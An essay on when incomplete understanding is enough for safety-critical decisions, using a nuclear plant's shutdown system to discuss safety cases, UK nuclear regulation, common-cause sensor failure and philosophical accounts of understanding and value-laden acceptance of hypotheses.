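# What counts as sufficient understanding for safety-critical decisions under residual uncertainty

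## The decision, the safety case and the uncertainty that remains

A safety-critical decision is a decision to build, start, change or keep using something that can kill or injure people when it goes wrong. Examples include licensing a nuclear reactor, approving an aircraft for passengers and releasing a powerful AI system. People have to make these decisions while some doubts remain, because tests and analyses must stop somewhere and some facts about a system come to light only in use. Engineers, regulators and philosophers have therefore begun to ask when an incomplete understanding is good enough to act on. The question carries legal weight in Britain, where nuclear operators already have to show a regulator that they understand their hazards. It is hard to answer because it is unclear what understanding consists of, or how one person could check that another has it.

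### The plant director's decision

Suppose the director of a new nuclear plant must decide whether to start it. The plant has an automatic shutdown system, in which a computer stops the reaction when a sensor's temperature or pressure reading crosses a fixed limit. Engineers call each occasion when the system has to act a "demand". The firm that developed the system claims that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

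The director decides whether to authorise the use of a system and answers for the outcome. The developer designed the shutdown system, tested it and wrote the document that justifies its use. An assessor who took no part in the design has read that document and looked for faults in it. In a real project, the developer and the assessor would each be a team, and a government inspector would check the work again.

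The developer's document is a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) divides such a case into a claim, which states the property at issue, evidence about the system's design and construction, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties other than safety.) Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the same three parts. Its June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, defines claims as assertions, arguments as the reasoning that supports them, and evidence as the underlying facts, such as test results, calculations and operating experience.

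For the shutdown system, the top claim is a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands. The developer supports it with four smaller claims: the limits are the right ones, the software compares readings with those limits correctly, the hardware is reliable enough, and the tests resemble the demands the plant will actually make. Each needs its own evidence. Design calculations support the choice of limits, a code review and a long run of simulated demands support the software, and failure records from other sites support the hardware.

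A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence because the argument explains why the evidence is sufficient, and critics can challenge that explanation. Older methods of assurance mostly supplied the evidence alone. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but, as Rushby points out, gives no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough. Such a list rests on experience with earlier systems, so it is a weaker guide to a new kind of system.

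Even so, the argument is not a proof. Most of its steps are inductive, so the evidence makes a claim likely but not certain. For example, a system that has passed every test can still fail on the next demand.

### What the director does not know

Residual uncertainty is everything relevant that is still unknown when the decision-maker decides. Some of it comes from chance variation in the world, usually called aleatory uncertainty. Suppose the true probability of failure on each demand is exactly one in 10,000, and the plant makes one demand a year for forty years. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^40, or about 1 in 250. The director could not learn from further study of the same system whether her plant will have a failure, or in which year.

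Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more work can reduce it. Suppose the developer generated the test demands with a computer model of the plant. The plant has never operated, so nobody has compared the model with how the plant actually behaves. If the model leaves out some slow form of overheating, the true figure might be one failure in 1,000 demands, which would raise the chance of a failure within forty years to about 1 in 25. The director doesn't know which figure is right. The assessor has recorded the problem and the developer has only partly answered it, so it is a residual doubt, meaning an identified objection to the safety case that nobody has fully answered.

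Residual uncertainty includes not only the listed residual doubts but also whatever nobody has thought of. Rushby attributes this to the task itself, because an assurance case should in principle deal with every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, and engineers have to search those possibly infinite spaces with finite resources. The most they can offer is very credible reasons to believe that the system will do no harm.

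Residual risk is a different quantity, the chance and severity of the harm that remains after the safety measures are in place. If the developer's figure is right and demands come once a year, the plant will overheat without an automatic shutdown about once in 10,000 years. How bad that would be depends on the containment building, whether an operator can intervene manually, and how many people live nearby. A director may find this risk too high even when it is known precisely, and may have good grounds for thinking it small even when it is known only vaguely.

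### Four questions that look like one

A signature on a safety case looks like a single yes. The director who signs has in fact taken a position on four questions:

- Is the system safe? The answer lies in the plant, the sensors and the software, whatever anyone has written about them.
- Is the argument good? That depends on the reasoning and on the evidence available at the time.
- Does the decision-maker understand the system and the argument? This is a fact about a person.
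- Should the decision-maker accept the remaining risk? Here benefits, alternatives, the law and the people exposed all come in.

Whether a plant is safe and whether its safety case gives good reason to think so are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose the shutdown system would fail only once in a million demands, but the developer ran all the tests on an earlier version of the software. The plant would be safe to start, but the safety case would give the director hardly any reason to think so. Now suppose the reasoning was careful and the tests were honest, but one batch of sensors had a manufacturing defect that nobody had grounds to suspect. The system would be dangerous despite the good argument for its safety.

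That second situation has occurred in aviation. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. In such a case, the argument that the software meets its requirements can be excellent, but the requirements themselves are dangerous. The plant director's equivalent worry is that the computer will correctly compare every reading with the wrong limit.

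The people who assess a safety argument can also misjudge it. Rushby distinguishes this fallibility, above all the tendency to look for confirmation of what one already believes, from the doubts people acknowledge about parts of the argument. An assessor with this bias can approve a bad case, and a director who relies on the assessor will then base a decision on that mistake.

A director can lack understanding even when the plant is safe and the argument for its safety is sound. Suppose she has read only the two-page summary and doesn't know what the shutdown system would do if the temperature rose more slowly than in any of the tests. Starting the plant will turn out well. But three years later, when the company changes its fuel supplier and the new fuel heats up differently, she will not notice that one of the four supporting claims no longer holds. Understanding is also different from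 approval, since a director who understands a bad argument will see exactly where it fails and refuse to start the plant.

Finally, she may be satisfied with the system, the argument and her own understanding, and still be right to say no, for example if a second, independent shutdown channel would cost very little. British operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a respectable failure figure is not enough. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (NS-TAST-GD-004, 2023) states that apparent compliance with numerical risk criteria does not by itself establish that a situation is acceptably safe. Conversely, one could argue that a town which would otherwise lose its heating in midwinter has reason to accept a somewhat higher risk for a few weeks, and no test record could settle whether that is right.

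### Where the demand for understanding comes from

In practice, engineers have addressed the question about understanding less explicitly than the other three. Developers document claims and evidence, and assessors record findings, but nobody routinely records what the person who signs understands. British nuclear regulators come closest to asking for such a record.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised in 2020) sets out eight fundamental principles. Under the fourth, FP.4, dutyholders "must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" of a site through a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment. A dutyholder is the person or organisation legally responsible for the site, in this case the company that runs the plant. ONR used "must" in the fundamental principles because of their legal standing, and "should" in most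 of its other principles. It drew the fundamental principles largely from those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but made safety assessment a separate principle rather than treating it as part of preventing accidents.

A company meets this duty through its safety case, which ONR's 2023 guide describes as the way dutyholders show that they understand the hazards and how to control them. Under the same guide, a company has to show that it is an "intelligent customer" for anything another party supplies to its safety case, meaning that it has its own staff who can judge what it is buying. The plant director's figure of one in 10,000 came from the developer. If nobody on her staff can explain what it is based on, the company falls short of FP.4 even if the figure is correct.

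ONR's Principles also identify two main groups who use a safety case, the people who operate and maintain the plant and the directors and senior managers who answer for it. ONR expects the case to give directors accurate and objective information, and the company should not write it afterwards to justify a decision it has already made. Potential weaknesses should be easy for a busy reader to find, for instance in the summary, and an unbalanced case can mislead the people who have to decide. Decisions made under uncertainty should be demonstrably conservative. ONR also warns that producing a safety case does not in itself make a plant safe, because people have to understand the case properly and put its requirements into practice.

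A finished safety case does not prove that anyone understood the plant. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that producing a good case used to be sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system. It was not evidence that the director, who did not write the case, understood it too. Even for the creators, the evidence was never entirely reliable, as the loss of a British military aircraft showed.

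In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost the Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, with fourteen service personnel aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found that the aircraft's safety case, which was prepared without AI, had failed in many ways. ONR reprints his list of common shortcomings for its inspectors. Some safety cases are so long and obscure that the main hazards are hard to find among the minor ones. Some owners hand the work to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft. Some authors set out to argue that the aircraft is safe and never ask what might make it unsafe. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and they could access it in full from only one computer terminal.

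Complaints about paperwork came up again in the Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025, led by John Fingleton for the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, the Taskforce's fifth recommendation called for a reset of how companies develop safety cases, to remove duplication and make them simpler. The association is a trade body whose members would benefit from less paperwork. Barrett and colleagues cite the Review for a separate and more serious complaint, that safety cases now risk becoming disconnected from the understanding that responsible decisions need. Cutting repetition may well help the plant director see how the argument works, but it won't help her if the shortened version omits the assumption about the plant model.

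In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the defence research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's research and engineering office published a joint report on the "software understanding gap". According to Bloomfield's summary in *Understanding* (2026), investment in producing software has outstripped investment in understanding it for decades, and owners and operators of critical systems can no longer verify that those systems work or are safe and secure. The agencies emphasised software that is secure by design and mathematical proof of correctness. Bloomfield agrees that proof would greatly increase confidence, but he thinks people would still have to know whether the models behind the proof fit the real system, how much doubt attaches to the tools, and how to explain the result to non-specialists. For example, a proof that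 the shutdown software matches its specification would not assure the director that the specification names the right temperature.

Bloomfield warns that tools can now generate, transform and summarise safety arguments quickly and in volume, and that the result may look coherent although nobody involved understands the system, the assumptions or the remaining risks. Reviewers can then mistake fluent text for their own comprehension. He therefore wants any such tool judged separately on how far it improves the making and checking of documents and on whether the people who use them understand more or less than before. A tool can improve the documents while reducing people's understanding. He says the retirement of experienced staff and heavy outsourcing make matters worse.

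The mechanism is plausible, and Nimrod shows that a safety case can exist without informing the people who most need it. But Bloomfield gives no count of AI-written safety cases that nobody understood, and he acknowledges that the research he cites on AI assistance weakening later understanding concerns programmers. The worry is so far a hypothesis, though one a regulator could reasonably act on early.

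ONR has begun to do so. Its June 2026 guide merges and shortens older guidance, and the only fundamental change to the standards it expects is a new passage on AI. Under that passage, a safety case should be transparent about where and how its authors used AI, and the company should apply enough oversight to be sure that the material suits its purpose. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), contains a similar expectation and keeps the words "effective understanding" in FP.4. The director or an inspector can learn from such a disclosure which pages a machine drafted, but not whether anyone has understood them.

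The nuclear principle also applies to a company, where knowledge is spread across many people. ONR accepts that no single individual is likely to know everything a safety analysis requires, and asks for an organisation that can bring the expertise together. Bloomfield extends the principle to the people who make the decisions. He argues that they must themselves understand the relevant risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them, and he proposes a document, the Understanding Basis, to justify why the understanding available for a decision is sufficient. The extension is attractive because it takes a person, such as a director, to be puzzled by a slow rise in temperature. But it also makes the standard harder to state. ONR can look for "effective understanding" in a company's staffing, analyses and supervision of suppliers, but applying the standard to one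 person deciding whether to start a plant requires specifying what she must be able to do before her understanding counts as effective.

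## What it means to understand a system

Suppose the company interviews two candidates for the director's job, and both have read the developer's safety case. The first has memorised it and can correctly recite the four supporting claims, the failure figure and the number of simulated demands. The interviewer then asks what would follow if the computer model of the plant left out some slow form of overheating. The first candidate can't answer, because the safety case doesn't cover this. The second answers that the code review and the hardware records would stand, but that the simulated demands would be much weaker evidence, since the model generated them. She also asks whether the developer used the same model to calculate the temperature limits.

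A person can know what a report says without understanding it. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. As Grimm (2021) notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Understanding*, a person can know that it is raining and know very little else about rain. Understanding concerns how things depend on one another. A mechanic who understands engines can work out how changing one part will affect another, even in an engine he has never seen before.

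One could object that the second candidate simply knows more facts about what depends on what. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa takes roughly this view, holding that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it and that the abilities involved are not special. Even if he is right, nobody learns those extra facts by memorizing the report.

A justified belief can fall short of understanding in a similar way. Suppose the assessor, who has rarely been wrong, tells the director that the hardware is reliable because similar hardware has worked well at other sites. She has good reason to believe him, but she may have only a vague idea of what makes the sites similar, and so no idea when the comparison would stop holding. Grimm reports a moral example from Alison Hills, in which someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because people owe help to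 the very needy, but hardly sees how the reason supports the conclusion. Hills thinks understanding takes "cognitive control", the ability to manipulate the reason and the conclusion and to draw further inferences from how they are related.

Testimony does sometimes pass on understanding. Grimm gives the example of a colleague who explains a late arrival with the single word "traffic". The listener seems to understand at once because she already knows how traffic affects journeys. A director who had once maintained temperature sensors might similarly gain understanding from a single sentence by the assessor.

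Some philosophers also think that a person can understand without knowing. Suppose four reports on the sensors circulate in the company, three of them plausible but wrong, and the director happens to read the right one. On the view of Hills and Duncan Pritchard, she can come to understand the sensors from it. She does not know that they work as the report describes, because she could easily have read another. Khalifa and others deny that luck affects understanding and knowledge differently. Either way, luck is a concern for a safety decision, because a company that picks its reports by chance will sooner or later pick a wrong one.

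Feeling that you understand a system is a poor guide to whether you do. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a bad explanation can clear up someone's puzzlement as well as a good one, and Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding. A director may feel lost yet answer every question about the shutdown system correctly. Another may look at a clear diagram of the system, feel that they understand it, and be unable to say what the computer does when two sensors disagree. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people overrate their understanding of bicycles and helicopters in the same way.

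### Elgin's theory

Bloomfield takes his idea of understanding from the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017). In the definition he quotes, understanding is a commitment to a comprehensive, connected body of information that rests on facts, responds to evidence, and allows nontrivial inferences and perhaps action.

Elgin calls the connected body an account, and it contains more than beliefs. In *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, an interview with 3:16 AM, she gives the example of a chemist who accepts the periodic table as the right way to sort substances and a statistical standard for how much data is enough. She says neither is a truth. In *Replies* (2020), she says that accepting something means being willing and able to use it in inference or action when one's aim is to find things out. The director's account of the shutdown system would therefore include the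 four supporting claims, the plant model, a rule for how many simulated demands suffice, and a view of how far to trust the developer.

The person must also grasp the account, which for Elgin means knowing how to use it. She borrows an example from Peter Lipton about an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. A student who can't put the explanation into words may still be able to use the orrery to show why some planets seem to reverse direction. If the student can also show what would happen if Mercury were a bit further from the sun, Elgin sees no reason to deny that the student understands. A director would need more, because she has to justify her decision to other people.

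A person can understand a system while accepting some things about it that are false. A felicitous falsehood is a simplification that is not literally true but aids understanding because of what it leaves out. Elgin's standard example, in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and ignores the attraction between its molecules. Physicists can make the equation as accurate as they like by adding terms for that attraction. At low pressure they still use the short version, because the extra terms would add nothing useful and would wrongly suggest that the attraction matters.

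Elgin argues that simplified models aid understanding and are not merely a concession to human limits. For example, nobody can solve the full equations for the shape of drops falling from a tap, so physicists treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and ignore gravity. According to Elgin, even someone who could solve the full equations would miss something, because the solution would not show that gravity makes no difference at that point, or that other liquids break in the same shape.

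Such an account needs tethering, a connection to the facts through evidence. Elgin explains this connection by comparing evidence with a paint sample card. The card has a certain colour and also stands for that colour, a relation she calls exemplification. It also has a size and a weight, but it doesn't stand for those. Similarly, a simulated demand in which the temperature climbs forty degrees in a minute can exemplify the shutdown system's response to fast rises, but not its response to slow ones, however often the developer repeats the simulation.

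The parts of an account then have to fit together. Elgin calls this fit reflective equilibrium: each commitment is reasonable in light of the others, and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. When a test result conflicts with the plant model, engineers may restore the fit by changing the model, discounting the test, or revising the standard by which they accepted tests of that kind. Any equilibrium is provisional, because a new result can upset it. The falsehoods in an account are provisional too. Elgin (2004), in an earlier paper also called *True Enough*, points out that theories containing them have testable consequences, so facts can defeat them.

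### Two sensors and one falsehood

Engineers use this kind of idealisation when they multiply failure probabilities. Suppose the plant has two temperature sensors, and the computer acts if either reading is too high. Each sensor fails to respond on one demand in 200. If the failures are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure makes the other's no more likely, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/200 × 1/200, or 1 in 40,000. This is well below the 1 in 10,000 that the developer claims for the whole system.

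Two sensors in one plant are never strictly independent. They share a building, a maintenance crew and often a manufacturer. Let p be the chance that a given sensor fails on a demand, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables both sensors at once. The chance of losing both is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where the first term covers shared causes and the second covers two separate faults that happen to coincide. (Engineers know this as the beta-factor model.)

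If β is 0.0001, shared causes raise the figure of 1 in 40,000 by about two per cent, and the director can ignore them. The simple multiplication then shows her that a second sensor cuts the failure rate two hundredfold because unrelated faults rarely coincide. A full history of each sensor's wiring, age and calibration would make that harder to see.

If β is 0.02, both sensors fail about once in 8,000 demands. That is five times the rate calculated by multiplication, and it exceeds the maximum failure rate the developer claims for the whole system. The error also leads to poor purchasing decisions because it exaggerates the benefit of a third sensor. If failures were independent, a third sensor would reduce the chance of all three failing to 1 in 8 million. If the shared causes disable all three, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, hardly better than with two.

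Shared causes dominate once β exceeds p, which here means that more than one failure in 200 has a shared cause. So the more reliable each sensor is, the smaller the shared fraction needed to invalidate the calculation. That fraction is also harder to estimate for reliable sensors, because they fail less often.

Elgin's remarks on the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics suggest how the director should read the multiplication. The model describes how gene variants would spread through the next generation if selection, migration, mutation and chance played no part. Elgin takes it to give the contribution of one factor, not the actual distribution. In the same way, p² gives the contribution of coincidence to double failures, and the mistake is to treat it as the total. Whether the total is close to p² depends on facts about the plant that the multiplication leaves out, such as who made the sensors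 and who calibrates them.

### Whether understanding has to be true

The sensors show that a false assumption can be useful, which few people would dispute. Elgin makes the stronger claim that falsehoods can be part of understanding. The abstract of *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023) contains a compact version of her argument, which one can spell out as follows:

1. Science gives people an understanding of its subjects, such as the behaviour of gases.
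2. Scientists use models and idealisations that they know to be false to do this.
3. These falsehoods are part of the understanding and not just a means of reaching it.
4. If understanding consisted only of true beliefs, no falsehood could be part of it.
5. So understanding does not consist only of true beliefs.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the fourth is nearly true by definition. Elgin supports the second by citing Paul Teller, who argues that even a plain statement of the speed of sound in a body of air is an idealisation, since the air's temperature and pressure vary within it. Most of her critics have challenged the third.

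Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding, like knowledge, is factive, so nobody can understand that something is true when it is false. He and others soften this by allowing some peripheral false beliefs if the central ones are true, a position called quasi-factive. Emma Gordon defends it with the case of Copernicus, who wrongly gave the sun an absolute position but, she thinks, still understood how the Earth moves, because the mistake wasn't central. Elgin replies that Copernicus was also wrong about circular orbits, an error much harder to treat as peripheral. She adds that the gas laws are false but central to how scientists understand gases. She seems right about gases, and the assumption of independence is just as central to the usual explanation of why two sensors are better than one.

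Another reply is to keep the model and change what people believe about it. Tamer Nawar suggests replacing "pV = nRT" with "approximately pV = nRT", which is true and which a physicist can believe. More generally, a model can be false while everything a person believes on its basis is true. Elgin answers that the replacements mostly cannot serve as premises in a calculation the way the originals do, though she grants that an approximate equation sometimes can. For engineering purposes, she dismisses the replacements too quickly. "The chance that both sensors fail is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000" is a good premise, and by the formula above it is true as long as no more than one failure in 200 has a shared cause. Elgin could respond that the formula still squares (1 − β)p, and so still falsely treats the remaining failures as independent, though this does less harm than treating all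 failures as independent.

Insa Lawler would accept that the falsehood is still there but deny that it matters. On her view, people use false models to reach true explanations, and understanding consists in grasping those truths. Soazig Le Bihan, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, similarly values the falsehoods only as a way of reaching the partial truths that models contain. Elgin objects that the truths, once extracted, would have nothing to support them. Without the gas models, a physicist would have no reason to believe the explanation. Elgin is right that the falsehood is indispensable to the reasons for a belief, since nobody could defend the figure for the two sensors without multiplying something. But the third premise says that the falsehood is part of the understanding itself, which a defender of Lawler can still reject.

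Michael Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He still allows idealisations because he thinks a good one is false only about things that make no difference to what is being explained. A model can falsely treat gas molecules as perfect spheres, for example, because their shape has no effect on how pressure varies with volume. Elgin agrees, but she disagrees with him about how much a model has to explain. Her test case is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together without describing how any species breeds. Strevens regards them as an incomplete schema, but Elgin thinks the recurrence of one pattern across so many mechanisms is itself worth understanding.

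For safety decisions, Strevens's position is stronger than Elgin's. If records from forty plants showed pairs of sensors failing together exactly as often as they would if their failures were independent, the director would have found a pattern of the kind Elgin values. She would still want to know why the pattern holds before relying on it in a forty-first plant, which may have bought both sensors from one batch.

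In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti seek a middle position and list "sufficient truth" as one of five conditions for the highest conceivable degree of understanding. The word "sufficient" leaves open which departures from the truth are harmless, the question on which the others disagree.

Hills bases her account of understanding on what a person can do. Elgin partly agrees, citing her for the idea that to grasp something is to be able to manipulate it for one's own ends. Critics such as Khalifa and Emily Sullivan object that ordinary knowledge also requires ability. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to notice if it is green.

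A more practical difficulty is that someone can be skilled at using an account without understanding the thing it describes. Gordon imagines Stella, a creationist who teaches the theory of evolution competently without accepting it. Elgin concludes that Stella understands the theory as one might understand a work of fiction, but doesn't understand how the diversity of life came about. A consultant who presents the safety case fluently but privately thinks the plant model is worthless would be in the same position. He could answer every question about the document without having the understanding of the hazards that ONR's principle calls for.

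### A consistent story that is false

Elgin relies on coherence to justify an account, but a false story can also be coherent. She raises this objection herself in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology* (2005). George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* is more coherent than most people's beliefs about real events, but nobody takes this as evidence that its events happened.

Elgin uses an invented theft to explain when coherence supports an account. Someone has stolen a Latin textbook from a school locker, and the three possible witnesses are a girl who is often lost in thought, a boy who forgets to wear his glasses, and a habitual liar. None of their reports would be strong evidence alone, but all three describe a thief with spiked green hair. They are not on speaking terms, so they can't have agreed on a story, and green hair is not something a person would guess. The best explanation is that they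 are telling the truth. Elgin concludes that coherence supports an account only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the account is at least roughly true. *Middlemarch* is also coherent, but the best explanation is its author's skill as a novelist, so its coherence is not evidence that the story is true.

Three unreliable witnesses who agree can be convincing if their errors are independent, just as two mediocre sensors can be safe together if their failures are independent. Suppose the developer's design calculations, simulated demands and operating manual all imply that the plant never heats up slowly. If all three come from one plant model, their agreement adds little evidence, because a single error in the model could make them all wrong.

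People who confabulate are a harder case, because they make up a coherent story without realising it. In a passage of *True Enough* that Bloomfield quotes, Elgin replies that making up such a story is more difficult than philosophers imagine. Confabulators keep their beliefs about the world consistent with one another by letting them conflict with their beliefs about what counts as good evidence. For example, a director who dismisses every awkward reading as an instrument fault can keep believing that the plant is healthy. But she has to break her own rules about when to trust an instrument, so her commitments as a whole don't fit together.

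Lisa Warenski pressed the objection with the case of the Central Park Five, young men whom New York courts convicted of a crime they had not committed. The convictions rested on a story that many white New Yorkers found coherent. Elgin answered that the story only seemed coherent. The confessions were made under duress and contradicted one another, and the defendants could not have got from one crime scene to the other in the time available.

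This is a good answer when a false story leaves traces that a careful person would notice, but a defective batch of sensors that nobody had grounds to suspect leaves none. The director's account of her plant could then meet every standard of coherence and still be false where it matters most. De Regt (2018), in his review of *True Enough*, finds Elgin ambiguous on this point. Elgin writes that understanding must somehow answer to the facts, but also that a representation is acceptable if it belongs to an account in reflective equilibrium. She can say that the director was right to accept her account at the time, but it is harder to say that the director understood her sensors. Those who require truth can say more simply that the director had good reasons for her account but did not understand the sensors.

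### A false model that predicts well

Suppose the plant has run for three years. The plant model treats the whole reactor core as if it had a single temperature, although some parts run hotter than others. Yet the model has predicted every reading to within two degrees. The company is about to change its fuel supplier, and the director has to decide whether she understands the core well enough to keep relying on the model. Three years of accurate predictions do not settle the question under any of these theories, but the theories differ about what else she needs.

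For Elgin, the falsehood does not in itself prevent understanding. The director can understand the core through the model if she accepts it as a simplification and has evidence that a single temperature captures what matters for her question. The three years of readings provide such evidence for the old fuel, but they do not exemplify how the new fuel behaves.

If Kvanvig is right, she has to ask how central the falsehood is, which depends on what she wants to know. It is marginal to how fast the core as a whole heats up, but central to whether one spot could overheat while the average stays normal.

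On Khalifa's view, the director must know a correct explanation, for instance that the old fuel conducted heat well enough to keep temperatures across the core nearly equal. She could have a perfect record of predictions without knowing this. Strevens would add that this fact also makes the idealisation legitimate, since the hot spots made no difference as long as they stayed small. If she knows the explanation, she knows to ask the new supplier how well its fuel conducts heat.

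To meet Hills's standard, she must be able to work out for herself how a fuel that conducts heat less well would affect the hottest part of the core, and why the model would not show that effect. If she can only cite the model's track record, she understands no more than the candidate who had memorised the report.

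## How much understanding a decision requires

Bloomfield's demand that decision-makers understand the risks for themselves does not specify how much understanding is enough, and guidance for practitioners rarely does either. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.3 Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, written for regulators of robots and autonomous systems, calls the necessary level of confidence a subjective judgement and contains only the words "To be determined" under "Practical guidance". In *Sufficient Assurance?*, Spriggs (2019) noticed that events of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a forum for British engineers, had often covered how to present assurance but never how to receive it.

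One can find four candidate standards in engineering, philosophy and decision theory. Applied to the director of the nuclear plant, they are:

- Near-complete understanding. People must understand almost everything about how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design deals with them, and why they can be sure all this was done correctly.
- A stakes threshold. The director may start the plant only if the probability that it is unsafe lies below a limit, and the limit falls as the harm from a mistake grows.
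- A stopping rule. She may stop investigating once no available inquiry is worth its cost.
- A gap test. There must be nothing she fails to grasp on which her decision turns.

These standards can give different verdicts on the same plant on the same day.

### Near-complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set the most demanding standard in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, where they treat near-complete understanding as the essence of justified confidence. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough. A catastrophic failure on an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance that it will survive another n hours. Engineers relying on tests alone would therefore have to test for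 around 115,000 years. Since airliners do fly safely, confidence in them must come largely from what engineers know about how the aircraft were built.

The argument is weaker for the plant's shutdown system, which is supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Simulating 10,000 demands at ten minutes each would take the developer about ten weeks. If the system passed them all, the same kind of reasoning would put the chance of a failure in the plant's forty real demands at about 1 in 250, which matches the developer's claim. But no number of simulations can show that the simulated demands resemble the real ones. The director's company therefore needs to understand the plant model thoroughly, though a rougher understanding is enough for much else.

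"Near-complete" is also hard to measure, because the percentage of facts someone knows doesn't show how much the missing ones matter. Suppose the director knows 990 of a thousand facts about the shutdown system. The missing ten might be the part numbers of some cable clips, or they might include the fact that both temperature sensors came from one defective batch.

No director could meet the standard alone, either. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly from the developers' point of view and for conventional computer-based systems, and they don't expect even assessors to reconstruct the developers' work. Near-complete understanding is a reasonable ambition for a whole development team, but requiring it of the person who signs would ground every airliner.

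Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain, as long as people have identified them and are confident that they would not change the decision. This is part of what they mean by an indefeasible argument. Whether a doubt is tolerable therefore depends on its bearing on the decision, not on how much of the system it concerns.

### A threshold that depends on the stakes

People commonly demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, turned this habit into an argument about science:

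1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He thought people should demand much more confidence about the drug. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they first took the Chicago pile, the earliest nuclear reactor, above its critical level. He wrote that it would be most interesting of all to learn whether anyone had consciously framed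 the problem that way.

Decision theory gives the fourth premise a formula. Suppose that starting a safe plant gains 1 unit, starting an unsafe one loses 999, and leaving the plant shut gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the plant is unsafe, the expected value of starting it is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 999 = 1 − 1,000p

which is positive only when p is below 0.001. In general, if a correct start gains G and a mistaken one loses L, the threshold is G/(G + L). For a plant beside a large city, where a mistake might lose 99,999, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000. (The law adds limits and duties of its own, so a British director could not settle the matter with this sum alone.)

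Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis in Rudner's sense makes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A doctor and a vet need different thresholds, so one verdict can't suit both. Choosing the stricter threshold doesn't help, because the vet would then discard vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each make their own decision.

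The same would hold if the company built two identical plants, one in the remote valley, where a mistake loses 999, and one beside the city. A 0.0005 probability of "unsafe" would be low enough for the first director but too high for the second. An assessor who wrote only "safe" would mislead the second director.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including that one. But he admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and that such a theory would be difficult to apply. He also acknowledged that physics books print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He thought these difficulties might defeat his own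 proposal but would not show that Rudner was right.

Jeffrey is right that the decision-maker should set the threshold, but he is too optimistic that an assessor can supply a probability without making a value judgment. If the evidence about the plant is compatible with any probability from 0.0002 to 0.003, and the assessor's form has room for only one figure, he has to choose. The director will start the plant if he writes 0.0005 but not if he writes 0.002, so he has to consider which error would be worse. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists in this position. She grants that critics rightly faulted his original argument, but repairs it by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate results and by distinguishing private from public decisions. The assessor could avoid some of the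 difficulty by reporting the whole range and explaining what produces it, but the director would then need to understand the system well enough to use the explanation.

### Whether the stakes change what a person knows

Rudner's claim was about accepting hypotheses. Some philosophers make a similar claim about knowledge. They hold that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake for them, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In the standard example, a woman remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday. If she has only a routine cheque to deposit, she seems to know that the bank will be open this Saturday. But if she will lose her house unless the deposit goes through, the same memory no longer seems enough for her to know this.

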